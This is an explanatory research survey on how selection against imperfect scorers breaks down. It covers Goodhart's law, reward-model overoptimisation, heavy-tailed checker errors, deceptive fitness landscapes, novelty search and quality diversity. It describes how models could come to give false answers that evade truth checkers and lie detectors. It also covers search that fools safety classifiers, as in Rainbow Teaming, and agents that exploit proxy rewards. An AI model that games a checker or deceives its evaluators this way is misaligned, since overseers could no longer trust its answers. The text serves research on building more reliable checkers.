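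*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, such as "yes" and "no". Selection can at most make the model always give the preferred output, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when every individual answer is so unlikely that a batch rarely contains the same one twice, as with long answers. On short factual questions, it can greatly overstate how far selection has moved the model.

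### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

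Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the score. Candidates with very high scores tend to be both good and lucky, so they are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score's advantage that reflects real quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). When the two variances are equal, half the advantage is real. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but under these assumptions a higher score still predicts higher quality.

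In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Krcah's pole-shaped creatures are an example, since the height of the lowest block had been a reasonable measure of jumping for creatures with ordinary bodies. The evasive liars in the worked example are another. Up to a score of 2, a higher score goes with more truth, but only liars score above 2. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the region for learned checkers often consists of outputs that were rare in the checker's training data.

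Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure, or something that affects it, without changing the quality it is meant to measure. A teacher who alters grades does not teach the students anything. Similarly, the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to have a recognisable style, but training a model to write in that style would not teach it any facts.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A model would be an example if it recognised a truth checker and chose its answers to get past it. The evasive liars don't need such a goal, because selection spreads their style whether or not they represent the checker.

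### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how these effects grow as selection gets stronger. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-era language models to score well on the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

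The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept increasing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β is the rate at which the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 6.25, or an n of about 1,400. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to n = 60,000.

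Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, and warn that the curves might not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies, which theirs were not.

They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between gold score and divergence. It acted like stopping early, and the worked example suggests why. With a penalty of strength β (not the β in the curves), the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Breeding for g generations multiplies each starting share by the score to the power g. A weaker penalty therefore has much the same effect as more generations. With the example's rewards and starting shares, truthful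 answers outnumber evasive ones only when β is above about 0.047. The penalty protects truthfulness here because the starting model almost never evades.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length, a well-known exploit, did not solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

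*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, more optimisation cannot help and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%.

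They tested the dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it follows the √ln M formula exactly.

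None of these studies measured truthfulness. The gold standard in the two reward-model experiments was another model's preferences, so a false answer would count as a success if that model scored it highly. The results apply most directly to checkers learned from labelled examples, such as activation-based lie detectors and model judges. They suggest that a fixed checker of this kind can support only a limited amount of selection, and that the limit depends on how much labelled data it was trained on.

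### When errors have heavy tails

The harm also depends on how large a checker's rare errors can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

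Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty can compensate for such errors. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. An error is light-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls at least exponentially as that size grows, and heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and gaining no true quality.

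When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the reference model by changing very few answers. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A model that gives answers with errors above 1,000 once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 1.5, at a divergence of only 0.013. If it gives answers with errors above a million once in a million times, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to about 0.00003. With a light-tailed error, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, giving answers with errors above 1,000 once in a thousand times raises the average by about 1, but the divergence is about 0.99. Such answers are so improbable under the reference model that giving them even this rarely incurs a large penalty.

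The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. They also found that the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts were consistent with light tails. In a separate test, they searched for texts that a reward model overrated. If a model had produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its average score would have risen by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it cannot rule out larger errors.

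These findings do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurred because the errors depended on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score contains errors only for answers whose quality is within one standard deviation of the mean. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet selecting for extreme scores yields answers of only average quality, because extreme scores come more often from large positive errors than from exceptional quality.

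If a checker scores each answer as true or false, its errors cannot be independent of whether the answer is true, because it can wrongly pass only a false answer. Most truth checkers have bounded scores, since a share of supported claims cannot exceed 100% and an ordinary verdict is either pass or fail. Bounded scores rule out the catastrophic case, in which a few enormous errors dominate the average. They do not rule out the slower failure in the worked example, where truthfulness fell to 8% even though no reward exceeded 2. A developer who rewards a model with a detector's raw output, which may have no upper limit, gives up even that limited protection.

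## What is a deceptive landscape, and is truth-telling hard to reach on one?

In evolutionary computation, a deceptive landscape is a search problem in which following the score leads away from the best solution. The term has nothing to do with lying, and it applies whether the candidates are bridges, timetables or language models.

In the example with three kinds of model, a few evasive liars existed from the start, so selection only had to multiply them. Usually a search has to reach its best candidates through a series of poorer ones, each of which must score well enough to survive. The same may apply to truthful models. If every step from a model's current behaviour towards truthful answers lowers its score, selection may never produce a truthful model, even if truthful answers would score highest.

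### Fitness landscapes

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932. It is a map of all possible candidates, on which a candidate's height is its score and its neighbours are the candidates one mutation away. If the candidates are strings of four bits and a mutation flips one bit, the neighbours of 0110 are 1110, 0010, 0100 and 0111. A local optimum is a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours, and the global optimum has the highest score anywhere. The simplest search method, hill climbing, keeps one candidate and moves to a better neighbour until no neighbour is better. It stops at the first local optimum it reaches, which may score far lower than the global optimum.

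The shape of the landscape also depends on how the algorithm makes new candidates. Many evolutionary algorithms use crossover, which joins the first part of one parent to the last part of another. *Examining the Role of Local Optima and Schema Processing in Genetic Search* (Rana, 1999) describes an example by Culberson in which a five-bit string scores one point for each 1. With single-bit mutations there is only one peak, because flipping any 0 raises the score. Culberson then considered an algorithm that only crosses a string with its exact opposite, and gave each pair the score of its better member. The pair 00100 and 11011 scores 4, but every crossover of the two produces a pair that scores 3, so the original pair is a local optimum even though the task has not changed.

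### Schemata and the minimal deceptive problem

Researchers first defined deception for genetic algorithms, which evolve strings using mutation and crossover. The definition relies on schemata, patterns that fix some bits and leave the others open. The schema 1\*\*0, for example, covers the four strings that begin with 1 and end with 0. Every four-bit string belongs to 16 schemata, so scoring it provides a little evidence about all 16.

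*What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) explains the building blocks hypothesis, which says that a genetic algorithm first finds short patterns with high average scores and then combines them into longer ones. This works if the best short patterns are parts of the best string, but in a deceptive problem they are not.

David Goldberg introduced this idea in 1987 with the minimal deceptive problem, which has only two bits. These scores give an example:

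| String | Score |
|---|---|
| 00 | 6 |
| 01 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 11 | 8 |

The best string is 11, but strings that begin with 0 average 5.5 and those that begin with 1 average 5, so the evidence about the first bit is misleading. The evidence about the second bit is correct, since strings that end with 1 average 6.5 and those that end with 0 average 4. A hill climber that starts at 00 stays there because both neighbours score lower.

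Two bits are too few for both comparisons to mislead. For that to happen, 00 and 01 together would have to outscore 10 and 11, and 00 and 10 together would have to outscore 01 and 11. If we add the two conditions, the scores of 01 and 10 cancel, so 00 would have to outscore 11, and 11 could not be the best string.

### The four-bit trap

With four bits, every comparison that looks at only some of the bits can mislead. Trap functions, which *A multiset model of multi-species evolution to solve big deceptive problems* (2015) credits to Ackley, do this with a simple rule. The string 1111 scores 4. Any other string scores 3 minus its number of 1s, so 0000 scores 3 and a string with three 1s scores 0.

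Of the eight strings that begin with 0, one scores 3, three score 2, three score 1 and one scores 0, an average of 1.5. Of the eight that begin with 1, one scores 2, three score 1, three score 0 and one scores 4, an average of 1.125. Fixing more bits gives these averages:

| Bits fixed | Average if they are all 0 | Average if they are all 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Two | 2 | 1.25 |
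| Three | 2.5 | 2 |
| All four | 3 | 4 |

Patterns that mix 0s and 1s do worse than the all-0 patterns in every row. The 1s do better only in the complete string, 1111. An algorithm that builds on the best short patterns will therefore arrive at 0000, the exact opposite of the best string. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993) note in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* that when a problem has one best string and every shorter pattern misleads, the patterns always lead to the exact opposite of that string.

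The trap only works if the strings are long enough. *Improving genetic algorithms performance via deterministic population shrinkage* (2024) points out that a two-bit version is not deceptive and that a three-bit version is on the borderline. The best string is one of only two strings averaged for 1\* in the two-bit version, but one of eight averaged for 1\*\*\* in the four-bit version, so its high score raises the average less. The best string's score also can't be too high. If 1111 scored more than 7, every row of the table would favour 1s, though a hill climber at 0000 would still be stuck because its neighbours' scores would not change.

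Researchers make harder tests by joining several traps and adding their scores. Ten four-bit traps make a 40-bit string with one global optimum and 1,023 other local optima. A hill climber that always takes the best available step solves a single trap from 5 of the 16 possible starts: 1111 and the four strings with three 1s. It solves all ten from about one random start in 113,000. As *iBOA* (2008) explains, an algorithm has to treat the four bits of each group together, because statistics on fewer bits mislead it. An algorithm that knew the groups could find the answer with 160 evaluations by trying all 16 settings of each, while trying every 40-bit string would take about a trillion.

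This is why Forrest and Mitchell call deception a property of a problem's representation rather than of the problem itself. A better representation removes it in principle, but finding one is usually intractable.

### Does deception explain why problems are hard?

Das and Whitley (1991) titled a paper *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. Forrest and Mitchell disagreed. They studied functions devised by Reiko Tanese on which a genetic algorithm did badly and simple hill climbing did better, and proved that these functions could not be fully deceptive. The main difficulty was that many parts of the score depended on the same bits, so improving one part spoiled another. Short patterns of bits were also uninformative rather than misleading.

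One of the Royal Road functions divides 64 bits into eight blocks and awards eight points for each block that is all 1s. It is not deceptive, and Forrest and a colleague designed it to suit genetic algorithms, yet Rana reports that a simple hill climber consistently beat the genetic algorithm on it. Conversely, deceptive problems can be easy, for instance when the deception is slight. *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* argues that long patterns will rarely be totally deceptive, because crossover can assemble them by many routes and every route would have to be misleading.

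Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected that the averages cover all possible strings, while an algorithm only has the strings in its current population. In the four-bit trap, a population without 1111 gives the pattern 111\* an average of 0, worse than the 2 in the table. In a population with equal numbers of 0000 and 1111, strings that begin with 1 average 4 and strings that begin with 0 average 3, so the averages correctly point towards 1111. Whether the trap misleads an algorithm therefore depends on its starting population.

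In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* (1995), Jones and Forrest proposed a measure that doesn't use schemata, the correlation between a candidate's score and its distance from the best solution. Distance is usually the number of bits that differ. A correlation near −1 means that scores rise steadily as candidates get closer. By the usual thresholds, a problem is straightforward if the correlation is below −0.15 and misleading if it is above 0.15. The four-bit trap has a correlation of 0.34. Jones and Forrest report that the measure classified easy deceptive problems as easy and difficult non-deceptive ones as difficult.

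The measure can fail when the correlation is near zero. In *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, Altenberg (1997) built a function that scores strings by how rarely they switch between 0 and 1, then adjusted it so that scores had no correlation with distance from the best string. The measure predicts that a genetic algorithm will do no better than random search on this function. Yet a genetic algorithm using only crossover found the best 24-bit string in all 200 runs, and the best 50-bit string in 41% of runs after trying about a billionth of the possibilities. Crossover is very effective at joining long stretches of identical bits, which the measure misses because it defines distance as the number of differing bits. A better predictor in this case was how often offspring scored higher than their parents. Altenberg left open whether strong correlations can mislead in the same way.

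The measure also requires knowing the best solution in advance. A developer could compute it for factual questions with known answers, but not for the open questions where truth checkers are most useful.

### Misleading paths and wrong maxima

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use a looser definition, in which a problem is deceptive if following the slope of the score leads to local optima. One of their examples is a two-legged robot that scores higher for falling farther, although falling farther has little to do with learning to walk. They blame the objective rather than the algorithm, and Lehman (2012) calls the objective "often a broken compass". They propose novelty search, which ignores the objective and rewards new behaviour.

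In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune evolved wheeled robots to get through a maze, scoring each robot higher the closer it ended to the goal. A dead end lies just below the goal, and robots tend to get stuck there because leaving means moving farther from the goal. Each run lasted up to 2,000 generations of 250 robots. The team needed 306 runs to get 50 robots that solved the maze, a success rate of about 16%.

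The maze has a misleading path, but its measure is right at the maximum, because a robot with the best possible score has reached the goal. Other measures have a wrong maximum, meaning the highest-scoring behaviour is not the one the developer wanted. For example, the program that kept a language model's entire cache instead of shrinking it replaced a good program only because the search went on for longer.

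The four-bit trap can represent either a misleading path or a wrong maximum. Suppose that 1111 stands for detailed, accurate answers and 0000 for vague ones. Hill climbing usually ends at the vague answers, while a search that tries all 16 strings finds the accurate ones. Now suppose that 0000 stands for truthful answers and 1111 for a false answer that the checker cannot detect. Hill climbing usually ends at the truthful answers, and the exhaustive search finds the false one. The scores are identical in both cases, but a stronger search fixes only the misleading path. When the maximum is wrong, a deceptive landscape can protect the developer by making that maximum hard to find.

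"Stronger" here means exploring more widely, including among candidates that score poorly for a while. Harsher selection discards poor candidates sooner, which can worsen the effect of a misleading path. In a small test problem in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, the global maximum lay beyond a region of lower scores, and higher selection intensity was a significant disadvantage.

A developer facing a misleading path should explore more or reward intermediate steps, while one facing a wrong maximum should fix the checker, or else limit the search by stopping early or using a KL penalty. The developer can't tell from the score which remedy is appropriate, because finding 1111 raises it from 3 to 4 in both cases. To find out, they could search harder and independently check the truthfulness of a sample of answers. If truthfulness rises with the score, the path was the problem, but if it falls,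 the maximum is probably wrong.

Forrest and Mitchell remark that in some deceptive problems the second-best solution is almost as good as the best, and that for many applications it would not matter which one the algorithm found. With a truth checker it could matter a lot, because a true answer and a false one may differ only slightly in score.

### Vague answers and undetected lies

The minimal deceptive problem above shows how vagueness could become a local optimum. Let the first bit record whether a model gives a specific figure and the second whether it looks the figure up. A vague answer without a search scores 6. Looking up the figure but still answering vaguely scores 5, because the search takes time. Giving a figure without looking it up scores 2, because it is often wrong, and doing both scores 8. A vague model that doesn't search therefore loses points by making either change alone.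 If the developer first has it look everything up, giving specific figures raises its score from 5 to 8, with no further drop to cross.

Minimal answers can be either kind of failure, depending on how answers are scored. Suppose a fact-checking program scores each answer by the percentage of its claims that documents support. An answer with one safe claim already scores 100, the maximum, so searching harder will not help.

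The developer could add two points for every supported claim. The minimal answer would then score 102 and a ten-claim answer with every claim correct would score 120, so the highest score would go to a long, accurate answer. But a model that gets 70% of the claims right in its ten-claim answers would score only 84 for them, and it would have to get more than 85% right to beat the minimal answer. Selection would push such a model towards minimal answers, which would give it no practice at longer ones. The developer could avoid this by requiring long answers until accuracy passes 85%.

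These arguments use invented numbers. In experiments, models selected for factuality have shifted to shorter answers, but that alone does not show that the landscape was deceptive. Showing that would require evidence that longer, accurate answers would have scored higher.

The claim that undetected lies are a wrong maximum also begins with an argument. Under the rewards in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a style of lying that reliably escaped the detector would earn the highest reward. Only experiments can show whether training finds such a style. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed under heavy optimisation is a measured example of a wrong maximum, but it did not concern truth.

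Many truth checkers produce a tie instead. If the verdict is pass or fail, a true answer and a successful evasion both get full marks, just as a program that sorted correctly and one that returned an empty list both passed GenProg's tests. The outcome then depends on which one the search reaches first and how easily it can reach each.

When a language model already knows a fact, the truth should often be easy to reach. If 5% of its answers to a question are true, a batch of 64 samples has a 96% chance of containing at least one true answer, which training can reward immediately. If only one in a million of its answers is true, the chance falls to about 0.006%, and training has to approach the truth through other answers. A vague reply or a confident guess is much easier to reach. Admitting ignorance is honest and just as easy to reach, but selection will favour it only if the checker scores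 it above a guess.

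## What did novelty search find, and would it help with truth?

When selecting by score leads a search into a dead end, one remedy is novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In several experiments, it reached the goal more often than searches that rewarded progress toward it. If the same held for language models, developers might get more truthful models by relying less on a truth checker's score.

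### How novelty search works

The algorithm, as Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, present it, needs a description of behaviour, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, they used the coordinates of the place where it ended up. The algorithm also needs an archive, a permanent list of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. Each generation then goes like this:

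1. The program runs every candidate and records its behaviour.
2. It measures the distance from each behaviour to the others in the current population and the archive, and averages the k smallest distances. This average is the candidate's novelty score.
3. It adds candidates whose novelty score exceeds a threshold to the archive.
4. It breeds the next generation from the candidates with the highest novelty scores.

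If x is a candidate's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, the novelty score is:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

Suppose robots move along a corridor, earlier ones stopped 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres from the start, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 1.5 metres scores 0.5, because its two nearest neighbours are each half a metre away. One that stops at 6 metres scores 4. Once several robots have stopped near 6 metres, another that stops there scores low, so the search favours other places. The program still tests each candidate against the goal, but only to determine when to end the search.

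Novelty search doesn't have to try every controller, because many different controllers do the same thing. Thousands of neural networks might steer a robot into the same corner, and only the first few would get a high novelty score for it. The details of the algorithm matter somewhat. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015), in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, compared settings in six mazes, with 180 runs for each setting. They found that measuring novelty against the 15 nearest neighbours (k = 15) worked fairly well in all six, and that an archive of randomly chosen candidates was generally better than an archive of the most novel ones.

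### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a medium maze and a hard maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three kinds of reward. Fitness search rewarded robots for ending near the goal, novelty search rewarded them for ending where few others had, and random selection gave them random scores. The medium maze had dead ends close to the goal. The hard maze was more deceptive, because robots had to pass through areas with much lower fitness to reach the goal. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 40 and, where the paper reports it, the average number of robots tested per successful run.

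| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 (18,274 robots) | 40 (56,334 robots) | 21 |
| Hard | 39 (35,109 robots) | 3 | 4 |

In the hard maze, a robot's distance from the goal guided the search no better than random numbers did. But Lehman and Stanley chose these mazes because they expected them to be deceptive, so the results show how much novelty search can help on deceptive problems but don't show how common such problems are. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

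Their other experiment used a problem that nobody had designed to be deceptive. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and novelty search described its behaviour by the position of its centre of mass at each second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for fitness search. Novelty search's best single walker went 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from fitness search.

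The gaits suggest why. Walking needs a rhythm, but a robot that has just begun to swing its legs rhythmically usually falls, and fitness search discards it in favour of one that gets farther by toppling. More than 40% of the fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewards a new way of falling as much as any other new behaviour. Once the search has found a few ways of falling, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do something new. Novelty search found a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs.

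### Fixed habits in the T-maze

In a T-maze, a robot goes up a corridor and turns left or right to find a reward. Researchers can move the reward during the robot's lifetime, and the best robots learn from experience where it is. But a robot that always turns left will find it some of the time, and a slight ability to learn may add almost nothing to the score. Risi, Stanley and colleagues explain in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn* (2009) that fitness search is therefore likely to produce robots with fixed habits. Novelty search did significantly better, because a robot that learns behaves differently from one that doesn't, even before learning improves its score. In a longer follow-up, *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (2010), Risi, Hughes and Stanley found that novelty search discovered possible intermediate steps towards learning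 that fitness search missed.

A language model could fall into a similar trap on a benchmark of popular myths, where always answering "No" may score better than looking up evidence badly. A reward for novelty could help the model get past this stage, provided the description of behaviour recorded whether the model's answers changed when the evidence did.

### Images that evolution could not find twice

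Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed images. A small network draws each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates. A visitor sees 15 images and picks the most appealing, and the program fills the next screen with altered copies of it. Visitors can publish their results for others to continue. After 74 generations, one line of images led to a convincing skull. Earlier images in the line looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

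Woolley (2012), in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, tried to evolve six of the published images again with the same algorithm, but replaced the visitors with a fitness function that measured resemblance to the target. Each image got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The runs succeeded 14 times for the simplest image, 11 times for a crescent and once for an eye. No run reproduced the skull, a butterfly or an abstract pattern that had originally taken only five generations. The successful copies also had clumsy networks. Those for the simplest image averaged 23 connections, while the original had five.

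Woolley's explanation is that the ancestors of an image usually don't look like it. The early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would have penalised them even more.

The comparison is uneven, though, because Woolley chose his targets from images that visitors had already found, and they had published more than 8,000 by 2012. Someone found a skull without anyone setting out to breed one, but that does not mean undirected search finds skulls reliably. Woolley accepts this, noting that people who come to the site with a particular image in mind often find it frustrating. He proposes judging such a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That standard would not suit a developer who needs the true answer to a particular question.

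### Where novelty search fails

Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into endless empty space. Novelty search then solved it in 5 runs out of 100, not significantly better than the 2 out of 100 for fitness search. A robot could always do something new by stopping somewhere else in the open, without learning anything about getting through a maze. In the open maze that Gomes and colleagues used, 99.5% of the reachable space was irrelevant to the goal.

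Language is more like the open field than the walled maze. Walls and gravity limit what a robot can do, but a model can write an almost unlimited number of different answers, most of them false or meaningless. Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to have trouble with problems that lack physical limits, such as sorting items into categories.

Results also depend on how the researcher describes behaviour, although both long and crude descriptions can work. Novelty search still solved the hard maze when Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last. It also succeeded when they divided the maze into 16 squares and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical, though it needed about three times as many tests. But when they described each robot only by its fitness, novelty search succeeded in just 11 runs out of 40. Robots at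 the same distance from the goal then counted as identical, even if one was stuck in a dead end and the other was on the right path. A truth checker's score would be a similarly poor description, because a true answer and an undetected lie can get the same score.

Novelty can also be a misleading reward. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play the game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen looked different enough from every stored screen. The agent soon left the starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. Because the picture kept changing, the agent earned rewards more easily by staying there than by travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a bigger difference between screens.

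New screens were a proxy for exploration, just as distance had been a proxy for walking. A language model rewarded for novel answers could also exploit the reward easily, by inventing endless names, dates and quotations. Whidden's fix would not stop it, because one invented biography can differ from another as much as the developer requires.

### Minimal criteria and quality diversity

Researchers have tried to keep the benefits of novelty search while discouraging irrelevant behaviour. One approach is to set a minimal criterion, a requirement that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce.

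The requirement can bring back the original problem if it depends on a misleading score. Gomes and colleagues tested a version that gave a novelty score of zero to every robot below the median fitness of its generation. It did better than pure novelty search in the less deceptive mazes but worse in the highly deceptive ones, probably because robots on their way out of a dead end fell below the median. The two methods that worked best overall rewarded both novelty and fitness. One gave them equal weight in a single score, and the other favoured robots that no other robot beat on both measures.

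Quality diversity goes further by looking for a good candidate of every kind. *Quality Diversity* (2016) defines the aim as finding the best possible performer in each region of the space of behaviours, with every region equally important. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). It works as follows:

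1. The researcher chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. For a walking robot, the features might be how much of the time each foot touches the ground.
2. The program tests some random candidates. The features of each one determine its cell, and a separate quality score measures how well it performs, such as how fast it walks.
3. If the cell is empty, the program stores the candidate there. If not, it keeps whichever of the two candidates has the higher quality score.
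4. The program picks a stored candidate, makes an altered copy, tests the copy and returns to step 3.

Candidates compete only within their own cell, so a slow walker with an unusual gait can survive and later give rise to a fast one. Mouret (2018) points out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that this requires a large number of tests.

This structure could limit the damage from an evasion. In the earlier example with three kinds of model, evasive liars took over because every model competed with every other. In an archive, they could take over only the cells that matched their behaviour. An answer that admits ignorance could survive in its own cell, even if the checker preferred a confident guess. But a truthful answer is safe only if the features separate it from the lies. Topic, length and tone don't reliably separate them, and a developer with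 a feature that did would already have a good truth checker.

An archive can also encourage exploits, because they may be the only way to fill some cells. Dharna and colleagues describe a related algorithm that searched for ways a humanoid robot could walk, sorted by how long each foot was on the ground. The researchers assumed that walking without using the feet was impossible. After they removed a rule that ended each trial when the robot fell, the robot slid along on its hips with its feet almost never touching the ground. MAP-Elites had earlier found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which turned upside down. In an archive of answers to questions, a cell for precise figures about something nobody has measured could be filled only with made-up figures.

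### A checker that does not drive the search

Pure novelty search never uses a truth checker's scores, so it cannot breed candidates to exploit the checker. But it also does not favour true answers over evasions, and someone still has to decide which candidates to keep. In the mazes this was easy, because a robot within five units of the goal really had reached it. A developer looking for truthful models would have to use a truth checker to make that decision.

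Even occasional random errors would then matter, because a long search gives the checker many chances to make one. Suppose the test for reaching the goal had wrongly passed one failed robot in 10,000. Successful novelty searches in the hard maze tested 35,109 robots on average, and a search of that length would have had about a 97% chance of at least one false success, even if no robot had evolved towards fooling the test.

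Novelty search is a remedy for a misleading path, as in the hard maze, and not for a wrong maximum.

### A checker as a minimum requirement

A developer could require every answer to pass the truth checker and then reward novelty among those that do. This removes one incentive for evasion, since scoring above the pass mark earns no extra reward. But it also discards the language model's existing tendency to give true answers.

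Suppose the answer to a question is a year in the twentieth century, so one answer is true and 99 are false. The checker passes the true answer and 10 of the false ones. A search that explored all the passing answers equally would return the true one only 1 time in 11, or 9%. Now suppose the developer instead samples answers from a model that gets the year right 60% of the time, and the checker passes a tenth of its wrong answers. Of every 100 samples, 60 true answers and 4 false ones pass, so 94% of the passing answers are true. The checker is equally strict in both cases, but the novelty search tries every false year as often as the true one.

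The developer could avoid this by describing how the model finds an answer instead of what the answer is. They might search for varied methods, such as consulting different sources or working from different evidence, and require each method to get a set of known answers right. A different wrong year would then not count as new behaviour.

### A checker as one axis of an archive

A developer could also define the cells by the checker's score and the kind of question, with a separate quality score for something like clarity. The archive would then contain clear answers at every level of the checker's score, and the developer could verify some from each level by hand. If the share of true answers rises with the score up to some level and then falls, the checker stops being reliable at roughly that level.

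The search would still be rewarded for reaching the empty cells with high scores, and it could reach them by misleading the checker. This happened in ACES, the puzzle-writing system whose archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. A full archive is evidence of variety only if the features are accurate. The developer also has to choose which answers to use, and choosing those with the highest checker scores would bring back the pressure the archive was meant to remove.

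### Searching for a checker's errors

A more promising use of quality diversity is to search for false answers that the checker passes. The cells could represent different topics and ways of misleading, such as leaving out a fact or changing the order of events. An answer's quality would be its score from the checker. The search would map the checker's weaknesses, including rare ones that a typical sample of lies would miss.

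Mouret suggests that the best candidates in different cells are likely to be genetically similar. If that is also true of evasions, a trick that works on one topic could spread through the archive with small changes, and the map would show how general it is.

Such a search needs a second evaluator to confirm that the answers are false, and the search may exploit that evaluator instead. Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to test the safety of language models, had this problem. It was meant to collect a varied archive of prompts that made a target model give unsafe responses, and it scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response was unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search also found prompts that fooled the classifier. These prompts were so unlike the classifier's training data that it labelled safe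 responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The team replaced the classifier with a judge that compared candidates, which was harder to exploit.

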